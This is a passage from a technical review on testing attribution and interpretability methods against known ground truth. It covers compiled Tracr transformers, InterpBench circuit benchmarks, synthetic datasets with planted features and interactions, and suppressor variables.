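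Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. RASP's instructions roughly match what a transformer's layers can do. Its basic object is a sequence operation, which produces one value for each position of the input. Two sequence operations are built in: "tokens" returns the input itself, and "indices" numbers the positions from 0. For the input "hello", "indices" gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

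A program can build a new sequence by applying the same function at every position, as an MLP does. For example, multiplying the indices by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

It can also move information between positions, as an attention head does. A selector compares every pair of positions and records a 1 where the comparison holds and a 0 where it doesn't. For each position, an aggregate instruction then averages the values at the positions it selects. Suppose position 0 selects only itself, position 1 selects nothing, and position 2 selects positions 0 and 1. Aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 then gives 10, 0 and 15.

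The main example of Lindner and colleagues calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are x:

is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, ≤)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

The first line marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx", the output is 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

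### Six steps from program to weights

Tracr first represents the program as a graph with one node for each operation. It then lists the values each node could produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. Third, it translates the nodes one by one, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and select–aggregate pairs into attention heads. Fourth, it assigns these parts to layers so that each result is computed before another part uses it.

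In the fifth step, Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable in every layer. A variable with a few possible values gets one dimension per value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. This is the "one-hot" code that Hao used for symbols. A numerical variable gets a single dimension. In the sixth step, Tracr writes out the weight matrices for a standard transformer implementation.

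The compiled fraction program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token and position codes, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. One MLP and one attention layer perform all the computation. The model has two more layers that do nothing, because the architecture alternates between attention and MLP layers and starts with attention.

An attention head must attend to at least one token, because softmax makes its weights sum to 1. Tracr therefore puts a start token before every input, and a head attends to that token when no other token qualifies. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer in an ordinary transformer.

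### Which tokens earned the 0.5

At the last position of "xacx", the program's output is

f = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄) / 4

where mᵢ is 1 if token i is an x and 0 otherwise. Each token contributes separately, so there are no interaction effects to divide. With a fixed replacement for each token, occlusion and the Shapley value give the same scores. The scores still depend on the replacement:

| What takes a token's place | x | a | c | x | Sum |
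|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token other than x, such as b | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| An x | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Nothing (one token deleted at a time) | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

With b as the baseline, the two x's account for the output's rise from 0 to 0.5. With x as the baseline, a and c account for its fall from 1 to 0.5. Deleting a token also changes the number of tokens in the average. For example, deleting the a leaves "xcx", which gives an output of ⅔, so the a scores ½ − ⅔ ≈ −0.17.

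All three rows are correct, so the program alone doesn't determine which tokens should get credit for the 0.5. Someone testing an attribution method on this model has to choose a baseline before judging whether a score of zero for `a` is correct.

Other outputs of the same program provide a test that does not depend on the choice of baseline. The output at the second position is also ½, but it depends only on the first two tokens, so any credit given to the c or the final x is an error. The program also treats a, b and c alike. If the baseline is "xbcx", which is the input with a replaced by b, a correct attribution gives the a zero credit.

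### The copied token and the tokens that place it

Sorting separates two ways in which a token can matter. Lindner and colleagues' program for sorting numbers without repeats has four lines. The first selects, for each token, the tokens that are smaller. The second counts them and stores the count as target_pos, which is the position where the token belongs. (The listing in the paper has ≤ instead of <, which would also count the token itself and place every token one position too late, but the text describes the strict comparison.) The third line finds, for each output position, the token whose target_pos matches it, and the fourth copies that token there. For the input 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, and the output is 1, 2, 3.

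The program copies the middle output, 2, from the last input token. The other tokens also matter, because 2 goes in the middle when one of them is smaller and the other is larger.

Let f be 1 if the middle output is 2 and 0 otherwise, and let the baseline be 6, 4, 5. The program requires inputs without repeats, and no mixture of the input and this baseline has any. The value of f is 1 exactly when the 1 and the 2 are both present. For example, if the baseline's 4 replaces the 1, the input becomes 3, 4, 2 and the middle output is 3. The whole change in f from baseline to input is therefore an interaction effect between the 1 and the 2, as in the AND function.

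| Method | 3 | 1 | 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All credit to the copied token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 3 scores zero only because its replacement, 6, is also larger than 2. If the replacement were 0, the sorted list would be 0, 1, 2, and the middle output would be 1.

The last row of the table is complete and does not leak, so it passes both measures from the start of this report. It is also a sensible answer to the question of where the 2 came from. But it gives no credit to the 1, without which the middle output would have been 3. To count that as an error, a tester needs a rule for dividing interaction effects, and the program does not provide one.

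### Flat tables, steep attention and the start token

Gradient×Input should give exactly that last row on the compiled sorting model because of how Tracr builds functions of a numerical variable. Lindner and colleagues describe an MLP whose first layer assigns the number to one of several buckets and whose second layer looks up the output for that bucket. The output does not change within a bucket, so the gradient there is zero.

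The count in the sorting program passes through a table of this kind. For a token with w smaller tokens, an attention head computes 1/(1 + w), and an MLP then converts this number to w. For the 2, w is 1 and the number is ½. A slight change from ½ leaves the number in the same bucket, so the count stays at 1. The gradient therefore doesn't reflect the other tokens' effect on where the 2 goes, and passes only through the path that copies the 2's value.

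*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists this kind of saturation as a known problem for Gradient×Input. Integrated Gradients can avoid it if its numerical sum includes points on the edges between buckets, but these edges may be narrow.

Attention can cause the opposite problem. Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100 before the softmax to bring the weights close to the 0s and 1s of a selector. A token that the selector rejects gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, times the weight of a selected one, so any leakage through it is negligible. But the softmax is not saturated among the selected tokens, and the factor of 100 makes it extremely sensitive to changes in their scores.

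In the fraction program, the last position gives each of the four tokens a weight of ¼. If zⱼ is the attention score of token j, then

∂f/∂zⱼ = ¼ × (mⱼ − f)

which is ⅛ for each x and −⅛ for a and c. The score zⱼ is 100 times an entry in the token's position code, and that entry is 1. Gradient×Input therefore gives 12.5 to the position code of each x and −12.5 to those of a and c.

If the table for is_x just passes on the entry for x, the token codes should get 0.25 for each x and 0 for a and c. Testers commonly add up all the entries at each position to get one score per token, which here would give 12.75 for each x and −12.5 for a and c. These four scores sum to 0.5, so the completeness gap G would be zero and would not reveal the problem. Scoring only the token codes avoids it, since the position codes are the same for every input of this length.

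An attribution method can also credit the start token for a count of other tokens. To compute 1/(1 + w), the attention head gives equal weight to the start token and the w selected tokens, but reads a value of 1 from the start token and 0 from the others. The selected tokens affect the result only by reducing the start token's share of the attention. If the method treats attention weights as constants, much as LRP passed no credit through the gates of Hao's networks, it gives the start token all the credit for the count. This would be leakage, because the start token is the same in every input and meets the definition of an unused input.

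These scores follow from the published description of the weights. Running the methods on compiled models would be a simple way to check them.

### Tests of tokens and tests of components

When Lindner and colleagues released Tracr in 2023, they named gradient-based attribution as one of the techniques it could help to test, but they did not test attribution themselves. There seems to be no published study that compares token attributions with a compiled program.

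The closest studies use trained transformers. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) tests a method for scoring tokens on models such as BERT and GPT-2, using synthetic datasets with a known ground truth. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares the token scores of four methods on sentences in which a name appears twice. All four did better than a random ranking in a test that alters tokens in order of score, but the paper says there is "no ground truth for this comparison" and does not claim its own method is better than the others.

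Most researchers who use compiled transformers have tested methods that find circuits. A circuit is the set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used Tracr models to test Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). ACDC replaces the signal a connection carries with the signal from a different input, and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The connections that remain should match the program.

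Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster approximation. It multiplies the change in a connection's signal by the gradient. This amounts to applying Gradient×Input to connections, with the other input as the baseline. A variant, EAP-IG, uses Integrated Gradients instead. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible without harming its performance.

Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

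O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, look for a circuit's attention heads instead of its connections. They train a small network to compress each head's output into one of a limited number of codes, and choose the heads that use many codes found only in examples where the model needs the circuit. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, the method had a higher AUROC than ACDC and subnetwork probing in all but one comparison. They scored it against circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by analysing trained models. Those circuits are less certain than the ones known from a compiled program.

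Even a perfect score for finding components would be little evidence about token attributions. In the fraction model, a circuit finder only has to identify the one MLP and the one attention head that do anything. It can do this without determining whether the attribution for the a in "xacx" should be 0 or −0.25.

Components do raise the same difficulty with interactions as inputs do. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, prove that changing two connections into the same component can have a joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. For small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, it is approximately

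Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where the matrix Q describes how the output curves as the component's input changes. If this is not zero, separate scores for the two connections cannot fully describe what they do.

Interaction effects between a network's internal components depend on the coordinates used to describe the network's state, as well as on the function and the baseline. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, finds with Tracr models that the same known computation can look like a sum of separate effects in one set of coordinates and require interaction terms in another.

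### Compressing a compiled model

Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. Most of them are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, while trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They added a matrix W that compresses the stream into fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to it and expands it whenever a layer reads from it. They froze all the other weights and trained W to reproduce both the final output and the output of every layer.

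The fraction model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. With 8 dimensions, W kept mostly separate directions for the x token, is_x and frac_prevs, and discarded the entries for a, b and c. This fits the program, which only needs to distinguish x from other tokens.

After compression, the sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to target_pos, a token's target position, which the original stores as a one-hot code and the compressed model appears to store as a single number. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the model worked, even though training had rewarded a match at every layer.

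This is a serious problem for tests of components, because the answer key is now partly wrong, but it matters less for tests of tokens. The function determines which tokens an output depends on, so a model that sorts correctly depends on its input tokens in the same way however it stores their positions. The key for tokens is wrong only where the compressed model makes mistakes. Gradient×Input might still give different scores for the two models, because a lookup table has flat stretches that a target position stored as a number may not have.

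### Training natural weights around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a new transformer to imitate the compiled one. They use interchange interventions, which run a model on one input while replacing part of its internal state with the state from another input. For example, running the fraction program on "xacx" with the values of is_x from "xxxx" changes the last output to 1. The new transformer has a component assigned to each component of the compiled model. Training penalises the new transformer whenever the same replacement gives different outputs in the two models.

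This method, which earlier work had used, never intervenes on components that have no counterpart in the program, so these spare components can also influence the output. Gupta and colleagues describe a network that computes 3x + 2 with perfect accuracy and passes every check on its assigned component, even though its spare components contribute to the result. Their stricter version also replaces the state of spare components and penalises any change in the output. The new models have up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr models usually have one or two, so there are spare heads to check.

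Gupta and colleagues trained 16 main models in this way until both kinds of intervention gave the right output every time on the validation data. The full collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. ACDC's behavior on ordinarily trained models was also closer to its behavior on the new models than to its behavior on Tracr models.

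Replacing a spare component's state with its average, or with its state on another input, had little effect on the output, but setting it to zero sometimes changed the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", though they add that many researchers consider setting components to zero unreliable. Their training allows a spare component to add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant for the same constant changes nothing. It also tests spare components only on inputs from the task. If an attribution method uses a baseline unlike those inputs, such as a vector of zeros, the spare components could respond to it, much as the extra channels in AttributionLab responded to black pixels.

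On the 16 main models, ACDC had significantly higher AUROCs than every other method except EAP-IG. When ACDC was compared with subnetwork probing on components, the p-value was about 0.0004, and a random ACDC result had roughly a 74% chance of beating a random subnetwork probing result. An earlier comparison on a handful of tasks had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but the lack of a significant difference across 16 models does not show that the two methods are equally good.

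Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to 100%, and suggest that the small gradients caused the poor result. EAP-IG did not seem to be affected. This is the closest that tests with known circuits have come to comparing the attribution formulas themselves, and the result fits the difference between Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients on functions that flatten out. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a related failure in trained networks, where the gradient approximation was negatively correlated with the measured effects once training had converged.

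Tan and colleagues later used models of this kind to train a graph neural network that predicts circuits in models it has not seen. Its median AUROC on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, while an existing method for explaining graph networks, adapted to transformers, reached 0.950. While building their dataset, they applied the training procedure to 30 more programs, and only 8 of the resulting models passed their check.

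Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the procedure to produce many models that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and trained 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Sun and Toneva could tell the six programs apart by comparing the models' internal representations, but they did not compare attributions.

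The same models would suit a larger version of Hao's experiment with two networks that give identical answers. Shapley values should be nearly the same for a sorting model and a counting model if their outputs agree on both the original input and the partly replaced inputs that the calculation uses. Methods that work backwards through the layers can still give the two models different attributions.

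Programs may also stop being the main source of such models. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had AI agents write transformer weights directly, without training. The strongest agent reached 100% accuracy in every run on 13 algorithmic tasks. The agents also built a readable sentiment classifier from 1,515 word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a negating word. The classifier is crude, but unlike programs for sorting and counting, it contains a known interaction between words in ordinary English sentences.

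### A minimum bar

Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar", not as full validation. Compiled models will always be simpler than trained ones, and a method could succeed by exploiting features that only compiled models have, such as a separate dimension for each variable. They add that a method could also conceivably fail on compiled models but work on real ones, if it relies on properties that compiled models lack.

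Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis and argue that methods that cannot find the circuits in its small models will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Their own explanation for EAP's poor results is a reason to doubt this. If the gradients are tiny because of how they trained the models, EAP might do better on a larger network with ordinary training. A failure on InterpBench is still good evidence against using a method on networks whose gradients have vanished.

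These models differ from language models in more than their weights. RASP selectors either pick a position or don't, and RASP programs give definite outputs, while a language model adjusts the probabilities of many possible next tokens. The InterpBench models, like Tracr's, also lack layer normalisation. In an ordinary transformer, layer normalisation rescales each position's numbers by an amount that depends on all of them, so changing one can alter the effect of the others. Tests on either kind of model can't show how well an attribution method handles this interaction.

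A compiled program also reflects its author's idea of how to do a task, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* objects that a trained model need not do it the same way. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), when Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had written RASP programs, the attention patterns matched the programs to varying degrees, and only partly for reversing a string. The answer key for a compiled model is still correct, because the model runs the program it was compiled from. But a method that handles the compiled version of a task may not handle a trained one.

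Researchers don't know the correct circuits in realistic models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) therefore scores circuits in trained language models by how much of the model's preference for the right answer they preserve. The method at the top of its leaderboard, presented in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), scores 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 1 means that a circuit preserves the full model's preference, so the top method's circuits greatly exaggerate it. Arora and colleagues point out that the measure has no upper limit and that even a random ordering of components scores about 0.25. They also measure how often the circuit still prefers the right answer, giving more weight to small circuits.

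## Networks trained on data with planted features and interactions

A model compiled from a program is guaranteed to use known inputs and interactions, but its weights look unlike any that training produces. The alternative is to train an ordinary network on data with planted features. The experimenter fills a table with random numbers, computes the label from a few columns and leaves the rest as noise. After training a network on the table, the experimenter runs the attribution methods and measures how much credit they give to the noise columns.

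That share equals the leakage measure L only if the network learned to use the informative columns and nothing else. The experimenter knows the rule that determines the labels but has to infer the rule the network learned.

### Checking what the network learned

High accuracy on new data is the usual evidence that a network uses the planted features. But a network can predict the labels well without using all of them, as the one that ignored its central objects did. It can also depend on noise columns too weakly to change many of its answers.

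A more direct test is to shuffle one noise column among the rows and compare the network's outputs before and after. If any output changes, the network uses that column, and an attribution method that credits it may be correct. Retraining with several random seeds guards against chance results in a single run, but not against a fault that every run shares.

Another safeguard is to test each attribution method on the planted function as well. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) does this with eight inputs. When a method is applied to the planted function itself, any error comes from the method. With a random forest, boosted trees or a neural network fitted to noisy samples, errors also come from interactions that are in the fitted model but not in the planted function.

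Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make accuracy stronger evidence that a network uses the planted feature. They randomly reassigned the labels on photographs of two similar bird species, so the bird no longer predicted the label. Then they altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. A network that did not use the alteration would be right half the time on average. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, which is practically impossible by luck on a test set of about 200 photographs.

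Zhou and colleagues measure the share of credit that falls anywhere in the region the alteration can occupy. They include unaltered photographs because a missing watermark is also evidence. They expected nearly all the credit to fall in that region. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the picture, it received on average only 69% of SHAP's credit, compared with the 40% it would receive from a random map.

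This is good evidence that the methods missed something the networks relied on, but weaker evidence that the remaining credit was false. A network trained on random labels can memorise some of the birds, and its outputs may then depend on plumage even though plumage never helps it classify new photographs.

### Twenty columns, five or six of them informative

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) applies the standard recipe to tables of 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. It computes a score for each class from the informative columns, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and labels each row with the highest-scoring class.

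| Dataset | Scores of the three classes | Informative columns | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sums of x₁ to x₅, with random weights | 5 | 92.1% |
| Sparse | sin x₁ + x₂²; x₃x₄ + x₅; cos(x₁ + x₂) + x₄² | 5 | 85.1% |
| Interaction | x₁x₂ + x₃; x₄x₅ + x₆; x₁x₄ + x₂x₅ | 6 | 84.0% |

The benchmark accompanies a new method, AGOP-IxG, which modifies Gradient×Input. If g is the gradient at the point under study, the score is

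aⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × (gM)ⱼ

where b is the training average. The matrix M averages the products of pairs of gradient entries over the training data, and Katakam discards its weakest directions. Columns on which the network's gradients are usually small therefore lose credit. A column that the network never uses has a gradient of zero everywhere and scores exactly zero.

Katakam generated new data and trained a new network for each of four seeds. For each dataset, the table gives the average rank correlation between a method's scores and the true scores, and the average share of credit the method gave to noise columns. Spreading credit evenly over all columns would give 70% or 75% of it to noise.

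| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707; 6.6% | 0.516; 24.4% | 0.534; 40.2% |
| SHAP | 0.642; 16.0% | 0.511; 40.9% | 0.466; 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559; 24.5% | 0.403; 45.3% | 0.432; 52.6% |
| Gradient×Input | 0.521; 29.9% | 0.400; 46.1% | 0.431; 53.6% |
| LIME | 0.696; 17.2% | 0.358; 61.9% | 0.230; 62.9% |

AGOP-IxG led throughout on the first two measures. On the third, the overlap between the highest-scoring columns and the true ones, LIME was slightly ahead on the linear data (0.915 against 0.895), and SHAP led by 0.001 on the sparse data. AGOP-IxG took at most a tenth of a second per dataset, while SHAP took about 33 seconds.

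The ground truth for the two non-linear datasets is input times gradient, calculated on the planted score, which favours gradient methods. It counts x₂² twice and gives almost nothing to sin x₁ near its peak. Gradient×Input would score perfectly on the planted function, while a correct Shapley value would not. Yet Gradient×Input finished well behind SHAP on the trained networks, so the networks' gradients must differ considerably from the planted ones. AGOP-IxG probably has an advantage because it averages out that difference.

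The key also appears to describe each class separately, while the network has to compare classes. Suppose the first class's score is x₁x₂ + x₃ and the second's is x₄x₅ + x₆. Based on the gradient of the first score, x₄, x₅ and x₆ have a true attribution of zero, but a large enough x₄x₅ + x₆ would change the prediction to the second class. Adding the same quantity to all three class scores changes no label, so the network cannot learn the separate scores in the key from the labels.

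A rank correlation of 1 is also not a realistic target, because 15 of the 20 true scores in the linear dataset are tied at zero. A method that ranks the five informative columns perfectly but gives the others tiny, unequal scores averages only about 0.76. AGOP-IxG and LIME are both close to that limit.

A more basic problem with the noise shares is that the networks may have used the noise columns. Every network reached 100% accuracy on its training data even though noise had changed some of the labels, so it must have memorised those examples, and the noise columns are an obvious way to tell them apart. Katakam attributes the whole gap in test accuracy on the sparse and interaction data to label noise. But if the noise is independent for each class, a rough calculation suggests that it changes about a tenth of the labels in the interaction dataset. A network that had learned the planted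 rule would then be right nearly 90% of the time, whereas the test accuracy was 84%.

Some of the attribution given to noise columns may therefore be accurate, and a method that filters it out may describe the planted rule better than it describes the network. Katakam scores only correctly classified examples, but this does not rule out the problem, because memorised examples can influence the network's outputs on other inputs. Shuffling the noise columns and rerunning the saved networks would show how much those columns affect the outputs.

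### Reference scores from a known distribution

A benchmark that calculates its reference scores from the network's own outputs need not assume that the network learned the planted rule. For conditional Shapley values, this is usually difficult because v(S) requires the distribution of the absent inputs given the present ones, which is usually unknown. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by drawing the inputs from distributions with known formulas. For example, if two inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, knowing that x₁ = a makes x₂ normal with mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ². The paper's library, XAI-Bench, averages the trained model's output over these conditional distributions and correlates each method's scores with the resulting Shapley values.

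On a network trained on curved but additive effects, with ρ = 0.5 between all inputs, the correlation was 0.93 for shapr, 0.81 for SHAP, 0.71 for LIME and −0.13 for breakDown, which removes inputs greedily. But breakDown came first on monotonicity, a conventional test that adds inputs in order of their scores and checks whether their effects rise or fall with those scores.

The result for shapr is unsurprising, because shapr is designed to estimate conditional Shapley values and the reference values are also conditional. These reference values also give credit to unused inputs. In XAI-Bench's linear datasets, the weights are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the rule does not use the first input. With two inputs, the rule is y = x₂. At (2, ½) with ρ = 0.5, a model that has learned this rule exactly has conditional Shapley values of ½ for x₁ and 0 for x₂. A method that correctly reported 0 and ½ would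 have a correlation of −1 with these values, the lowest possible score.

XAI-Bench also offers independent replacement, which gives x₁ an attribution of zero. Liu and colleagues recommend it for explaining why a model refused a loan, following Chen and colleagues' distinction between being true to the model and true to the data. Correlation ignores scale whichever reference a tester chooses, so the test, like AttributionLab's F1, can miss incomplete credit and over-crediting.

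### Functions with planted interactions

Other researchers plant interactions and test whether a method can find them. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) defines an interaction for the whole function instead of a single output. A set of inputs interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the set. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), the interacting sets that are not part of a larger one are {1,2} and {2,3,4}.

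Under this definition, every pair within a larger interacting set also interacts, but such a pair can have a Harsanyi dividend of zero. For example, in the function 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂x₃, the pair {1,2} has a dividend of zero at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, but it counts as an interaction here because x₂ matters only when x₁ is present. Whether a detector is right to report {1,2} therefore depends on which definition is used.

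One of the standard test functions has ten inputs:

F₁ = π^(x₁x₂) × √(2x₃) − arcsin(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) × √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇

*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (2020) includes this function, with different numbering, among eight functions and uses 30,000 sampled points per function for training and testing. The function's largest interacting sets are {1,2,3}, {3,5}, {7,8,9,10} and {2,7}. Input x₄ acts alone, and x₆ is unused. Of the 45 possible pairs, 11 interact.

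A detector ranks all the pairs and is scored by AUROC, as for circuits, but with true and false pairs in place of connections. F₁ has 11 true pairs and 34 false ones, which gives 11 × 34 = 374 comparisons. If one false pair ranks above all 11 true ones and the rest of the order is right, the AUROC is 363/374, or 0.97.

Tsang and colleagues introduced Neural Interaction Detection, which detects interactions from a trained network's weights. Inputs can interact only if their paths meet in a hidden neuron. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, the method averages the sizes of the weights from a set of inputs, using an average that is zero if any weight is zero. It then multiplies this average by an upper bound on how strongly the neuron can affect the output. Tsang and colleagues also tried adding a small separate network for each input, because the main network may otherwise create false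 interactions while fitting the inputs' individual effects.

Game theory offers a simpler family of test functions. A unanimity game pays 1 if every member of a set T is present, and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 0 or 1, that is the product of the inputs in T, so a sum of unanimity games is

f(x) = Σ over T of c(T) × Π over i in T of xᵢ

Suppose a function is a sum of products of distinct inputs, such as 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂x₃, and c(T) is the coefficient on the product of the inputs in T. When every input is 1 and every baseline value is 0, the Harsanyi dividend of T is exactly c(T), which the Shapley value divides equally among the members of T. A tester can therefore write such a function with a hundred inputs and know every effect without evaluating 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. But a network trained on samples from the function has its own dividends, and an attribution of the network should match those.

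Archipelago, a framework that detects interacting sets and then scores them, needs yet another answer key. *H-Sets* (2026) gives Archipelago's score for a set I as the output with only the inputs in I present minus the baseline output, or v(I) − v(∅) in the notation used here. For {1,2,3} in the function above, the score is 5, which combines the interaction effect of 2 with the 3 that x₁ produces alone. A tester who expected the dividend of 2 would wrongly call the extra 3 leakage.

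*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) reports some of the strongest recent results on such functions. Gao and Sun observe that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of inputs, even when the data contain none. Their method, LENS, trains two models on separate halves of the training data. For each pair, it computes the first model's average output at each point on a grid of the two inputs' values. It then subtracts the row and column means and adds back the overall mean, which leaves only the interaction. LENS keeps the pair if the second model reproduces enough of this pattern.

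On ten standard functions, LENS with XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, found 91% of the material interactions and reported no false pairs. DIAMOND, which compares real columns with artificial ones, found 45%. An interaction is material if it moves the predictions by at least 2% of their spread, so these percentages exclude weaker planted interactions. LENS ranked interactions about as well as TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley interactions for trees. Recall among the top 15 pairs was 0.88 for LENS and 0.87 for TreeSHAP.

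In the first model trained on French car-insurance data, the strongest interaction was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The fifth strongest was between age and region, and the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Gao and Sun reasonably reject the age-region interaction as a finding about insurance because it did not replicate well. But the first model contains it, so an attribution of that model's output should include it.

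### Suppressor variables

An input can also be a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the label but still improves the predictions. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure rises with age. A model can use age to correct the blood-pressure reading.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case:

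x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, f = x₁ − x₂ = s

The label s and the nuisance variable d are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The input x₂ alone gives no information about s. The input x₁ alone determines s when it is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0, so the best guess from x₁ is right 75% of the time. Given both inputs, f is always right.

All the averages are zero, so the baseline is (0, 0). Because the model is linear, occlusion, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with independent replacement give the same scores.

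| s, d | x₁, x₂ | Output | These four methods | Conditional Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0, −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |

In the second row, the suppressor gets all the credit, and the only input associated with the label gets none. Conditional replacement still gives the suppressor half of the credit.

Haufe, Wilming, Clark and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that, for most purposes, it is an error to credit an input that has no statistical association with the label, even if the model uses it. They propose the statistical association property, which rules out such credit. A doctor who sees credit on age may wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease, and a scientist may look for a mechanism linking the two. An auditor may think that a hiring model exploits an applicant's sex when the model is subtracting the influence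 of sex from another input.

The weight on a suppressor can be large. In another of their examples, x₁ contains the signal plus noise, and x₂ contains only noise correlated with the noise in x₁. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight that is −c × σ₁/σ₂ times the weight of x₁, where c is the correlation between the two noises and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, whose ratio has no upper limit.

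The reply is that the model does use the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues object that when the model removes the nuisance completely, changing the nuisance does not change the output. That is true of d, because changing d changes both inputs and f remains equal to s, but it is not true of x₂ as an input to the model. With x₁ at 0, changing x₂ from −1 to 1 changes the output from 1 to −1, and both combinations occur in the data. Erasing x₂ would also make the predictions worse, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge.

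Giving credit to a suppressor is therefore not leakage in the sense used here. The mistake is to read the score as evidence that the input predicts the label. Haufe and colleagues grant that most attribution methods aim to identify the inputs a model uses, and their criticism applies most strongly to people who draw conclusions about the world from those scores.

Their preferred remedy, Pattern, relates each input separately to the model's output. It gives x₂ zero attribution in the two-variable example because d and s are independent. But like conditional Shapley values, Pattern would credit an exact copy of x₁ even if the model ignored that copy.

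### Planted shapes on smooth backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the suppressor test to images. Its images show T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris blocks on backgrounds of 64 × 64 pixels. In the simplest task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. Other tasks multiply the shape into the background, move and rotate it, or make the label the XOR of whether each of two shapes is lighter or darker than its surroundings.

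The backgrounds were white noise, heavily smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can estimate the background level under the shape from a pixel beside it. The network can then subtract that level, which makes the pixel beside the shape a suppressor.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods. One measure was the share of absolute attribution that fell on the shapes' pixels. In the simplest task, they counted both shapes' positions as correct, because the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other. Scores were usually lower on smoothed noise than on white noise, and no method was best in every case. On the moving-shape and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds, an edge-detection filter with no access to the network scored higher than nearly all of the methods.

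The accuracy figures suggest that the networks did use the background. On the simplest task, the three types of model were right 88% to 90% of the time with white noise and at least 99.9% of the time with smoothed noise, even though the shape had only two thirds as much weight in the smoothed-noise images. The models probably did better because they subtracted the background. If so, some of the credit that Clark and colleagues count as false describes the networks correctly.

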